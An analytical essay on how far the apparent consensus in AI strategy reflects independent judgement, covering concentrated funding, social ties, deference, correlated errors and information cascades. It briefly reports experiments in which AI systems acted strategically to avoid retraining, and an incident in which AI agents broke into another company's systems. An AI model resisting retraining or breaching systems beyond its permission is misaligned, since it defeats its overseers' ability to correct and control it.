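# Deference, concentrated funding and social ties as sources of agreement in AI strategy

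## The field, its funders and what its members are said to agree on

AI strategy is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence may develop and which actions by laboratories, governments and funders would improve the outcome. People in the field advise legislators, help write AI companies' safety policies and steer a good deal of charitable money. They tend to give similar answers to several large questions, and outsiders without time to study the subject have to decide how much weight to give those answers.

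Suppose a civil servant asks fifty specialists whether AI could cause a catastrophe in the next few decades, and nearly all of them say yes. She then learns that one foundation's grants pay most of their salaries, and that many of them read the same long forecasting report before making up their minds. This doesn't make their answer wrong. The report may be excellent, and the foundation may have funded people who were already right. But she can't tell from the number who agree whether she has heard fifty independent assessments or closer to three.

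The field's visible agreement is an *apparent consensus*, because nobody has yet established its value as evidence. It might be *earned convergence*, agreement that arises because people respond, by separate routes, to evidence and argument. Or the field might be a *monoculture*, whose members agree largely because they share sources, funders, colleagues or selection filters. Mixtures are likely. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field, Campos and Schiff cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and they hold the field's peculiar intellectual culture partly responsible for it.

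Outsiders already rely on this small field. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The grant is no reason to distrust the investigation, but any agreement between Redwood and Coefficient Giving about the dangers of such agents is agreement between a grantee and its funder.

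### Who does the work, and how many they are

AI strategists work at think tanks and nonprofits such as GovAI and IAPS, in the policy and safety teams of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some work for the funders, where they both do research and choose grants. They share a few basic terms. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and most of the argument about it is over how fast it will happen.

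Nobody has a good count of the people working on AI strategy, and published counts usually cover AI safety as a whole, which includes the engineers and scientists who try to make AI systems behave as intended. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000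 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but declined to provide a better one.

Between one thousand and a few thousand people therefore probably worked on AI safety in 2025 and early 2026. Several hundred of them probably worked on AI strategy in the narrower sense. In a field that small, one popular report can reach almost everyone.

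Even if nobody from 2017 had left, more than nine in ten of the people working in the field in 2025 arrived after that year, when it already had its main funder, its vocabulary and its best-known authors. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will go through AI safety programmes in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, though not all of them will stay. But a typical member of the field met its arguments as an existing body of thought, which makes it harder to tell who checked the arguments and who accepted them without checking.

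### Funders and communities

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It remains closely tied to Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz* describes the couple as the organisation's main funders and lists Moskovitz as a board member. Other donors now supply a growing share of the money across all the causes it supports.

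When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it said that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". A funder has an interest in describing itself this way, but Campos and Schiff, who have no such interest, also find its influence hard to overstate. That influence makes Coefficient Giving the clearest example of a *central node*, a person or organisation whose money or judgement many others in the field depend on.

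The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks outside recommenders to assess applicants. One of them is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi. He had too little time to investigate every promising application seriously in 2024 or 2025, and he admits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". One of those heuristics was probably an applicant's standing among people he already trusted. A second funder can therefore rely on some of the same reputations as the first, even with a different procedure.

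The FTX Future Fund also made grants for most of 2022, using money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and ended when that business collapsed in November. More recent money comes from employees of the AI companies and from the OpenAI Foundation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI's success. If so, having more donors gives less protection than it appears to, because a crash in AI valuations would hit most of them at once.

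The field's members came largely from two overlapping communities. *Rationalists* gathered around the blog LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better. *Effective altruism*, which a group of Oxford academics named in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of helping others. It also shaped the largest funder. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces Moskovitz and Tuna's early interest in AI to the movement, though Tuna prefers to stress "the ideas over the label".

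Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. By 2005 its staff had concluded that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and MIRI turned to preventing that. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), produced most of the early influential writing. Campos and Schiff attribute to the two institutes the strong opinions that aligning AI with human values is an extremely difficult technical problem and that progress would at some point accelerate sharply. They also credit them with terms that researchers still use, including "alignment" and "corrigibility", which roughly means an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

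Around 2015 and 2016 influence passed to a newer group, which Campos and Schiff identify with Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. This group thought the technical problems were less intractable and expected capabilities to grow gradually, which would leave time to learn from each generation of systems. Some prominent members of the MIRI circle joined and led the organisations at the centre of the new group. This is evidence against the crudest version of the claim that the field is a monoculture, since people who shared a vocabulary and started from the same worry reached opposing conclusions about how AI would develop. The prevailing view changed at about the same time as who held the money, but the timing alone does not show which change caused the other.

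### Claims of fact, risk and strategy

"The field agrees" can mean agreement on quite different sorts of claim, and support for one sort does not carry over to the next.

The central claim of fact is that transformative AI may come within decades. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay that Open Philanthropy published before it changed its name, Berger and Oehlsen recall that this estimate felt very bold at the time and count it among early views that now seem accurate or even conservative. They have a point about the direction of events, but neither the arrival of transformative AI by 2036 nor its absence would refute a forecast of "at least 10%". A related claim, about takeoff, is that AI systems that automate software engineering may speed up AI research and so their own improvement. Berger and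 Oehlsen cite "early modeling" for this possibility. People outside the field can at least check claims of fact like these against measured progress, without taking any strategist's word for them.

Berger and Oehlsen worry about three risks from AI that could be catastrophic: extreme misuse, such as designing biological weapons or entrenching an authoritarian government; people losing control of AI agents; and changes so rapid that institutions cannot keep up and states stumble into conflict. Agreement that such dangers deserve attention extends well beyond any one funder's grantees. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The range of signatories is evidence of broad concern, but the statement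 gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

Direct tests are scarce in this field. An extinction happens only once, as Campos and Schiff point out, so there are no past cases to learn from. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the experiments Berger and Oehlsen mention in which AI systems acted strategically to avoid retraining. They then have to judge how far such behaviour carries over to much more capable systems.

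Claims of strategy say what to do. The usual list has these items:

- *Evaluations*: structured tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive.
- *If-then policies*: a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if its models reach a specific level of capability.
- *Rules tied to computing power*: export controls on advanced chips, and legal duties that fall only on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. California's SB 53, which Berger and Oehlsen list among the safeguards they value, draws its line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
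- *Working with the laboratories*: taking jobs there, advising them and testing their models, in the hope of making them more careful.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, lists similar achievements in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He counts government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and chip export controls as arguably among the most concrete progress on worst-case risks, and credits dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of public view.

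A strategy can fail even if every factual and risk claim behind it is true, because it also depends on how companies and governments respond. The standard example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI grow and so hastened the danger. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the same sum anyway, slightly earlier or from someone else, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. As Campos and Schiff explain, the two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. Agreement on strategy therefore deserves more suspicion than agreement on facts or risks, because errors in strategy take the longest to discover and the people who agree have often built their careers on it.

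### Disputes that remain open

People who work full time on AI risk disagree widely about the probability of disaster, with estimates ranging from a few per cent to above ninety. Much of the disagreement comes from how hard they think it is to make powerful AI safe. Those who think it manageable tend to favour using large language models to automate safety research, and Campos and Schiff find that they view OpenAI and Anthropic more favourably. Those who think it very hard expect that plan to fail or backfire. Many of them want to halt advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight, and mainly blame OpenAI and Anthropic for the race.

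MIRI is the best-known advocate of a halt. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, has won over at least one member of Congress, Greg Casar. Milder forms of the position are no longer confined to the companies' opponents. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An option to pause is much weaker than a halt, and much of the current argument is about the difference between them.

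People in the field also disagree about specific policies, and they can do so while agreeing about timelines and danger. A draft federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to retain licensed outside auditors, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Transformer reports that AI safety advocates are divided over whether the bill is good enough. The analyst Anton Leicht argues that it would start building federal capacity that the country urgently needs, and that waiting for a better Congress loses time. The case against it is that states could no longer tighten their own safety laws, while Congress has so far passed nothing to replace them.

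A survey of the field would also miss some disagreement, partly because people who find catastrophe implausible have little reason to take jobs preventing it. Researchers in AI ethics, who focus on issues such as bias, transparency and the distribution of power, often belong to separate institutions, and critics of the extreme-risk community regard some of its concerns as speculative.

Coefficient Giving's leaders say that they want dissent among the people they pay. Berger and Oehlsen give two examples from the Open Philanthropy years. The first is a contest for essays that would influence the organisation's views on AI risk, in which the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged those views. The second is a pair of studies on AI and biological weapons from groups it had funded. One study found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop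 new pathogens, while the other, from the think tank RAND, found that the models of the day did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The funder chose these examples itself, but they are specific and show that its grantees sometimes contradict its fears. The two biology studies differ over how dangerous particular models were, and an outsider cannot tell from either result whether a researcher who thought the whole question a poor use of money would have received a grant to say so.

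## When agreement is evidence, and when it is one opinion repeated

The civil servant's fifty specialists may amount to fifty assessments or to three, depending on how independent their opinions are. In Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, two people's opinions about a claim are *independent* if they meet two conditions. Assuming the claim is true, learning that one person believes it should make it neither more nor less likely that the other does. The same must hold assuming the claim is false.

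Independence has to be defined "given the truth", because otherwise no two competent people could be independent. If two students each get five in six questions right on the same yes-or-no test, they will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, so one student's answer is a good guide to the other's. But this is only because each answer is evidence of the right one, so someone who already knows the right answer learns nothing more about one student's answer from seeing the other's. This kind of correlation is harmless, and we would hope to find it among experts.

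Now suppose both students had the same teacher, who explains some topics well and others badly. Neither student copies, but they tend to go wrong on the same questions. Someone who knows the right answer and sees one student miss it should now expect the other to miss it too. This correlation makes their agreement weaker evidence, because it may come from the teacher's mistake, and an outsider who sees only two matching answers cannot tell whether it does.

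Barnett calculates that, for someone with no view of her own, one student's answer justifies a confidence of five in six, about 83%. If the other student independently agrees, either both are right (25 chances in 36) or both are wrong (1 in 36), so her confidence should rise to 25 in 26, about 96%. It should stay at 83% if the other student copied, and be somewhere in between if the two shared a teacher.

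People can lack independence even if they have never been in contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if each person discovered the rule alone, a million of their verdicts justify the same 90% confidence as one. Two AI forecasters who have never met can likewise share an error if both extrapolate the same misleading trend. But two friends paid by the same foundation can be independent on a question if each has tested it with a separate experiment. A common funder therefore gives an outsider a reason to look for shared errors, but doesn't establish that there are any. The outsider also has to check each claim separately because, as Barnett stresses, the same two people can be independent on one question and dependent on another.

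### How much each extra opinion adds

The classic result about combining independent opinions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question, the votes are independent, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six of them are right is about 75%. With 101 such judges, the chance that a majority is right is about 98%. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group makes the majority less reliable. When each of the eleven judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

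Condorcet concluded that larger groups do better and that very large ones are almost infallible. Philosophers dispute both conclusions, according to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann start from premises they consider defensible and prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They blame the misleading idea that large crowds cannot err on the premise of independence, which they call "notoriously violated".

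The trouble comes from *common causes*, which sway many opinions at once, such as a body of evidence that everyone has read. Suppose this evidence supports the right answer on 80% of questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads, so each is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. A majority of eleven is now right about 74% of the time, which is hardly worse than eleven independent judges. But a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time, and no larger crowd can do better, because when the evidence misleads, a larger crowd is more certain to be wrong. Going from eleven judges to 101 adds 23 percentage points when they are independent and 6 when they share their evidence. An outsider who treats a field of a thousand people as if it were a good panel of ten or twenty will therefore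 lose much less than she might fear.

Strategists often give estimates instead of votes, for instance the year in which they expect transformative AI. Averaging helps here because people's errors partly cancel. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of ten years and the errors are independent, the average of fifty forecasts has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. If the errors correlate, the part they share does not cancel. Write *n* for the number of forecasters, σ² for the variance of each one's error and ρ for the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average error is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. The *effective number* is the number of fully independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate:

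*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Fifty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, since 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2. Their average has a standard deviation of 5.6 years, compared with 1.4 if their errors were independent. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 50 people | 500 people | Ceiling |
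|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in daily life, reduces five hundred forecasters to about nineteen.

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating the real figure for AI strategists would require the same people's forecasts on many questions whose answers are now known, but the most important questions in this field have no answers yet. The formula also treats everyone as equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated, whereas a real field contains camps. Nobody can work out the correlation from the forecasts alone, and the more error people share, the more closely they appear to agree. If each person's errors have a standard deviation of ten years, the forecasts will scatter around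 their own average by about eight years when the errors correlate at 0.3, but by only about three when they correlate at 0.9.

Agreement among ten people is much stronger evidence if they reached their views independently than if nine of them copied the tenth. If a person is twice as likely to hold a view when it is true as when it is false, a Bayesian who hears that person's opinion should double her odds on the view. Ten independent opinions would multiply her odds by 2^10, or 1,024, but ten opinions that all came from one member of the group would only double them. If she started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, she would end above 99% in the first case and at about 18% in the second. If the ten belonged to two camps, each repeating a leader who had reached the view independently, she would end at about 31%.

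### How a group settles on the wrong answer

Many people learn what others have concluded before they make up their own minds. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can spoil a group's judgement even if every member reasons correctly. In an *information cascade*, people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop adding information of their own.

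In their basic model, people queue up and decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person receives a private signal about its worth and sees what everyone ahead has chosen, but not their signals. Suppose the choice is whether to adopt a forecasting method that is in fact sound, and each signal is right 70% of the time. Ana, Ben, Carla and David are at the front of the queue.

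1. Ana has nothing to go on except her signal, so she follows it.
2. Ben can infer Ana's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he chooses as she did. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carla sees two choices. If they differ, they cancel out, and she is in the position that Ana was in. If Ana and Ben both adopted the method, the odds that it is sound are about 3 to 1. An unfavourable signal of her own would still leave it 57% likely to be sound, so she adopts it whatever her signal.
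4. David knows that Carla would have adopted the method in any case, so her choice tells him nothing. He has the same public evidence as she had, and he adopts it too. So does everyone behind him.

Ana and Ben both adopt the sound method with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. They both reject it, which starts a cascade of rejection, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they split, and the process starts again with Carla and David. The share of wrong cascades is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 24.7%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,400.

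So the group settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, however many people join. Ana alone would have been wrong 30% of the time. Three people who each followed their own signal and then voted would be wrong about 22% of the time, so they would be more reliable than a thousand people choosing one after another.

Cascades can lead to rejection as easily as to adoption. The paper gives the example of a manuscript that two journals have turned down. A referee at a third journal who knows this, and who can't assess the manuscript's quality perfectly, has good reason to lean towards rejecting it too. A funder who learns that two others declined an applicant is in much the same position.

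How much people reveal about their reasons makes a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the queue with one in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. Everyone then learns of a contrary signal even if the person who received it went along with the crowd, and enough contrary signals will change the crowd's choice. Stating a probability would also help. Carla would announce 57% after an unfavourable signal and about 88% after a favourable one, so David could work out which she had seen. AI strategists do publish arguments and probabilities, and to that extent they are in less danger than the people in the model. A signature on an open letter or a decision to take a job reveals much less.

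A cascade is also fragile because it rests on very little information. A thousand people may have adopted the method, but their choices together convey only what Ana's and Ben's did. One published result against the method, no more reliable than a single private signal, would lower the odds in its favour from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The next person with an unfavourable signal of her own would then reject the method. If a modest piece of public evidence overturns a large consensus, that consensus was probably a cascade, or something close to one.

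### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers have argued over what makes a follower's opinion worthless as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she can side with the larger number. His main counterexample to siding with the larger number is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes on the subject. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as he is, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

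Goldman gives a Bayesian proof. Once the guru's opinion is known, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds on the claim by a ratio of two probabilities:

P(follower agrees | guru believes the claim, and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes the claim, and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A follower who agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right but only 40% when the guru is wrong doubles the odds by agreeing.

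A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions never add anything. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing, and he offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Followers are rarely assigned to gurus at random. Someone who looks for a trustworthy guru and chooses well has exercised judgement, so an outsider who learns of the choice may learn something about the guru.

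Jennifer Lackey argues this point most forcefully. *Introduction* (Christensen and Lackey 2013) describes her as arguing against the common assumption that several equally qualified people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett illustrates her argument with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. The student might check the answer first, or consider whether the classmate is good at logic. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous, and says that in either case his agreement gives an outsider some further reason to believe the answer. A student who copies uncritically adds no further reason, but in her view this is because he is thinking irrationally and so isn't the classmate's equal.

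Barnett accepts most of her verdicts but rejects her conclusion. He thinks we should ask how predictable the agreement was. If the student checks every answer he copies but never changes one, his checking gives an outsider no evidence, because the outsider could have predicted that the answers would match. Suppose instead that the classmate is right five times in six and the student catches half of her mistakes. Matching answers are then right 91% of the time, compared with 83% if he simply copies and 96% if he works independently. The student who vets his classmate and then copies blindly does supply evidence, but Barnett thinks it comes from the vetting. Once an outsider knows that the student judged her reliable, seeing him copy her answer adds nothing, and the outsider would have the same evidence if the student had missed the exam.

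The two sides are closer than their principles suggest. Goldman grants that a follower adds weight if he listens to the guru's reasons, looks for objections the guru never considered, and agrees only after answering them. But Barnett's view is more useful to an outsider, because it gives her something to estimate. If Beth persuades Chad with an argument, Barnett says the outsider should ask how likely Chad was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him either way, his agreement adds almost nothing.

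The same estimate applies to a field whose members have read the same report. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the dispute, Alves and Posselt discuss two specialists who read the same new book separately and both accept its thesis. They find it reasonable for a novice who hears both to be more confident than one who hears only one, because each specialist brought expertise to the reading. That seems right, up to a limit. Suppose that four in five reports that satisfy every careful reader turn out to be correct. Favourable readings, even from a thousand specialists, can then raise an outsider's confidence to 80% and no further, because they establish only that the report has no flaw of the kind careful readers find. To go beyond 80%, she would need evidence that does not depend on the report.

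Some agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. Barnett describes two people who look for chances to disagree, or whose skills are so different that they almost never make mistakes in the same area. In his extreme case, each is right five times in six and they disagree as often as that accuracy allows. They are then never both wrong, so an outsider can be certain of whatever they agree on. Real people will share some errors, but when two camps that regularly look for faults in each other's work accept the same claim, that should count for more than agreement between two allies.

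### Dependence is not evidence of error

None of these calculations gives the civil servant a reason to be less confident than she was before anyone spoke. Ten people who copy one informed person still double the odds. A queue caught in a cascade is still right three times in four. If she decides that her fifty specialists are worth about three independent ones, and each of the three doubles the odds, a starting confidence of 10% should still rise to 47%. Agreement that would have arisen whether or not the claim was true leaves her confidence unchanged. To lower it, she would need another fact, such as that the source they all rely on is wrong more often than it is right.

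She also has to apply the same discount to the people who disagree. If those who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe learned to do so from a few well-known sceptics, or from a profession in which the subject is unfashionable, she should count them as fewer independent opinions than there are people.

Once she has discounted both groups, the head count will be much weaker evidence than it seemed, and she will have to rely more on the arguments and measurements. Repetition does not make an argument any weaker. If forty of her fifty specialists rely on one forecasting report, the most useful thing she can do is find out how good the report is, and how many of the forty would have said so if it were bad.

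## Deference: who relies on whose judgement

*Deference* means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it. People who defer often don't say so, and a number copied from someone else looks the same as one worked out independently. To find out how many of her fifty specialists rely on the same report, the civil servant could start by asking them.

Effective altruists distinguish between *independent impressions* and *all-things-considered views*. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines your independent impression as what you would believe if you set aside the fact that other people believe what they do, though you may still use any of their reasons that you know. Your all-things-considered view also takes account of who disagrees with you and how far you trust them. MichaelA's own impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human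 extinction. Most people who have studied such risks don't seem to share that impression, so his all-things-considered view is closer to theirs, and he uses that view to choose his research and his jobs. He recommends being willing to report either kind of opinion and saying which one it is.

Suppose Nadia and Tom each think, from the arguments alone, that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. A well-known forecaster says 60%. Nadia and Tom consider her as good a judge as themselves, so each moves halfway and reports 40%. The civil servant averages all three answers and gets 47%. If Nadia and Tom had reported their independent impressions, the average would have been 33%. In the 47% average, the forecaster's opinion has two-thirds of the weight, because it makes up all of her own answer and half of each of the others. Nadia and Tom were both reasonable, and the civil servant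 could not have detected from the answers that the forecaster's opinion had been counted more than once.

### Borrowing a conclusion, a model or a question

The simplest form of deference is to adopt someone else's conclusion. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) suggests some honest ways to answer a question about timelines, such as saying that you defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called *Biological Anchors*, forecasts transformative AI from the computing power needed to train it.

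Another of Clarke's sample answers comes from someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. Two people who use the same model with different numbers can publish dates twenty years apart and still share any error in its design, so disagreement about the date does not show that their forecasts are independent. Other people build their own argument but borrow an estimate within it, such as how fast computing gets cheaper.

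Deferring to a group can be sensible on one part of a question and not on another. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives the example of early arguments about space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but astronomers had no expertise in building rockets that could produce it. Someone who deferred to astronomers on the whole question would have wrongly concluded that space travel was infeasible.

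People also defer to others about which questions matter. A researcher may learn from Yudkowsky to ask how likely an AI system is to seize power, then estimate a much lower probability than his. She would probably not list him among the people she defers to. People can widely agree about what to study even when their answers differ, and a list of their forecasts will not show that agreement.

A person can have reasons for a view and still lack an independent impression. Emrik, a forum user replying to Clarke, warned that when an admired person gives technical reasons for a forecast, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they were trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted that he had often done this himself. Emrik added that the arguments people hear are already filtered, since a speaker may not volunteer the counterarguments.

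### The case for deferring

Lewis defends a demanding version of deference, in which you should, in virtually all cases, give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other person equally well placed to judge. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, equally good judges of trees, who have heard all of each other's arguments and still disagree. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees he would make smaller errors than if he always favoured Adam or always favoured Beatrice. Adam has no more reason than the outsider to favour his own judgement, so he should say 60% too. If he then raises his estimate again because the leaf shapes look convincing, he counts that evidence twice, because his 80% already took it into account.

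More judges make the average better still, because more of their errors cancel. When others know far more than you do, Lewis thinks you should give your own opinion almost no weight, just as you would ignore a sundial if you could see an atomic clock. Lewis cites a poll of 38 economists who were split on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment and leaned towards favouring it overall. They all know the textbook argument against a minimum wage, so a student who thinks that argument settles the matter is probably missing something they know.

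This case relies partly on the premise that most people cannot check the arguments for themselves. Few people have time for a full assessment, and Clarke suspects that only a small fraction of those who state AI timelines have formed an independent impression. But an engineer who knows what chips cost can check one input to a forecast without assessing the rest.

A person who can't check the arguments also needs to know whose judgement to rely on. On minimum wages they can turn to economists, who have studied the subject for decades, but nobody has comparable experience of forecasting transformative AI. Lewis acknowledges that the right experts can be hard to identify. If someone in the early 1940s had asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming, experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing between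 the two groups requires looking at the subject itself, and Lewis grants that the many judgement calls involved make his method work less well.

The other premise is that the average of informed opinion usually beats your own. That advantage shrinks when people share errors, and Lewis himself allows for this in the case of religion. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10% and mostly disregards the fact that most people are believers, because they did not form the belief independently. If Nadia applied the same discount in AI strategy, she would still have a good reason to move towards other people's forecasts, but a poor basis for being confident in the forecast she reached.

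In 2017, Lewis thought that rationalists and effective altruists were not following his advice. He found them overconfident towards outside experts, but within their own communities he saw "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people". Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, describes a related habit he calls anti-deference, in which people still depend on someone's opinion but move away from it. For example, if nobody in AI safety takes the sceptic Gary Marcus seriously, his claim that current methods cannot produce general intelligence may lead them to expect it sooner.

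### What deference costs the group

Deference that makes each person more accurate can make the group less accurate. A commenter on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. People announce their guesses one at a time, and each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more weight people give the crowd's average, the more slowly it approaches the cow's true weight.

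To calculate the effect on forecasts, suppose a hundred forecasters follow this rule. The first has nobody to defer to, and each forecaster's own observation has an independent error with a standard deviation of ten years.

| Weight each person gives the crowd | Typical error of the hundredth person's forecast | Typical error of the average of all hundred | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 year | 100 |
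| One half | 5.1 years | 1.5 years | 42 |
| Nine-tenths | 6.0 years | 6.6 years | 2.3 |

The hundredth forecaster is better off deferring in both cases. But when everyone gives nine-tenths of the weight to the crowd, the first person's observation makes up about two-thirds of the final average, and the other ninety-nine people add little. The forecasters could avoid this loss of information by announcing their own observations alongside their adjusted forecasts.

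Deference also leaves fewer people looking for flaws. Lewis concedes that if everyone relied on the consensus, nobody would find new evidence or discover where the experts had gone wrong. He suggests that researchers keep two opinions. A researcher can develop her own model and argue publicly that the experts are mistaken, while privately accepting that she is probably the one who is wrong.

This is difficult, and Lewis himself wonders whether people can bear to spend their careers on ideas they expect to fail, and whether groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. Several people who commented on the posts by MichaelA and Clarke doubt that anyone can keep the two opinions apart for long. One forecaster, who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years, says he usually states probabilities close to his independent impression to avoid starting a chain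 of deference. But he also finds the two opinions hard to separate, because he formed his views by talking to many people.

People may also choose different jobs depending on whether they act on their independent impressions or their all-things-considered views. A forum user called xccf argued to MichaelA that if everyone acts on much the same all-things-considered view, too many people will prepare for the scenario the group considers most likely. Acting on independent impressions would spread their work over more possibilities. MichaelA replied that skills matter too, since Alice may be much better suited to the problem that Bob considers important, and that a community can spread its work deliberately. That would require someone to track who is working on what. Otherwise, xccf's worry seems more realistic in a field where many people choose careers after reading the same advice.

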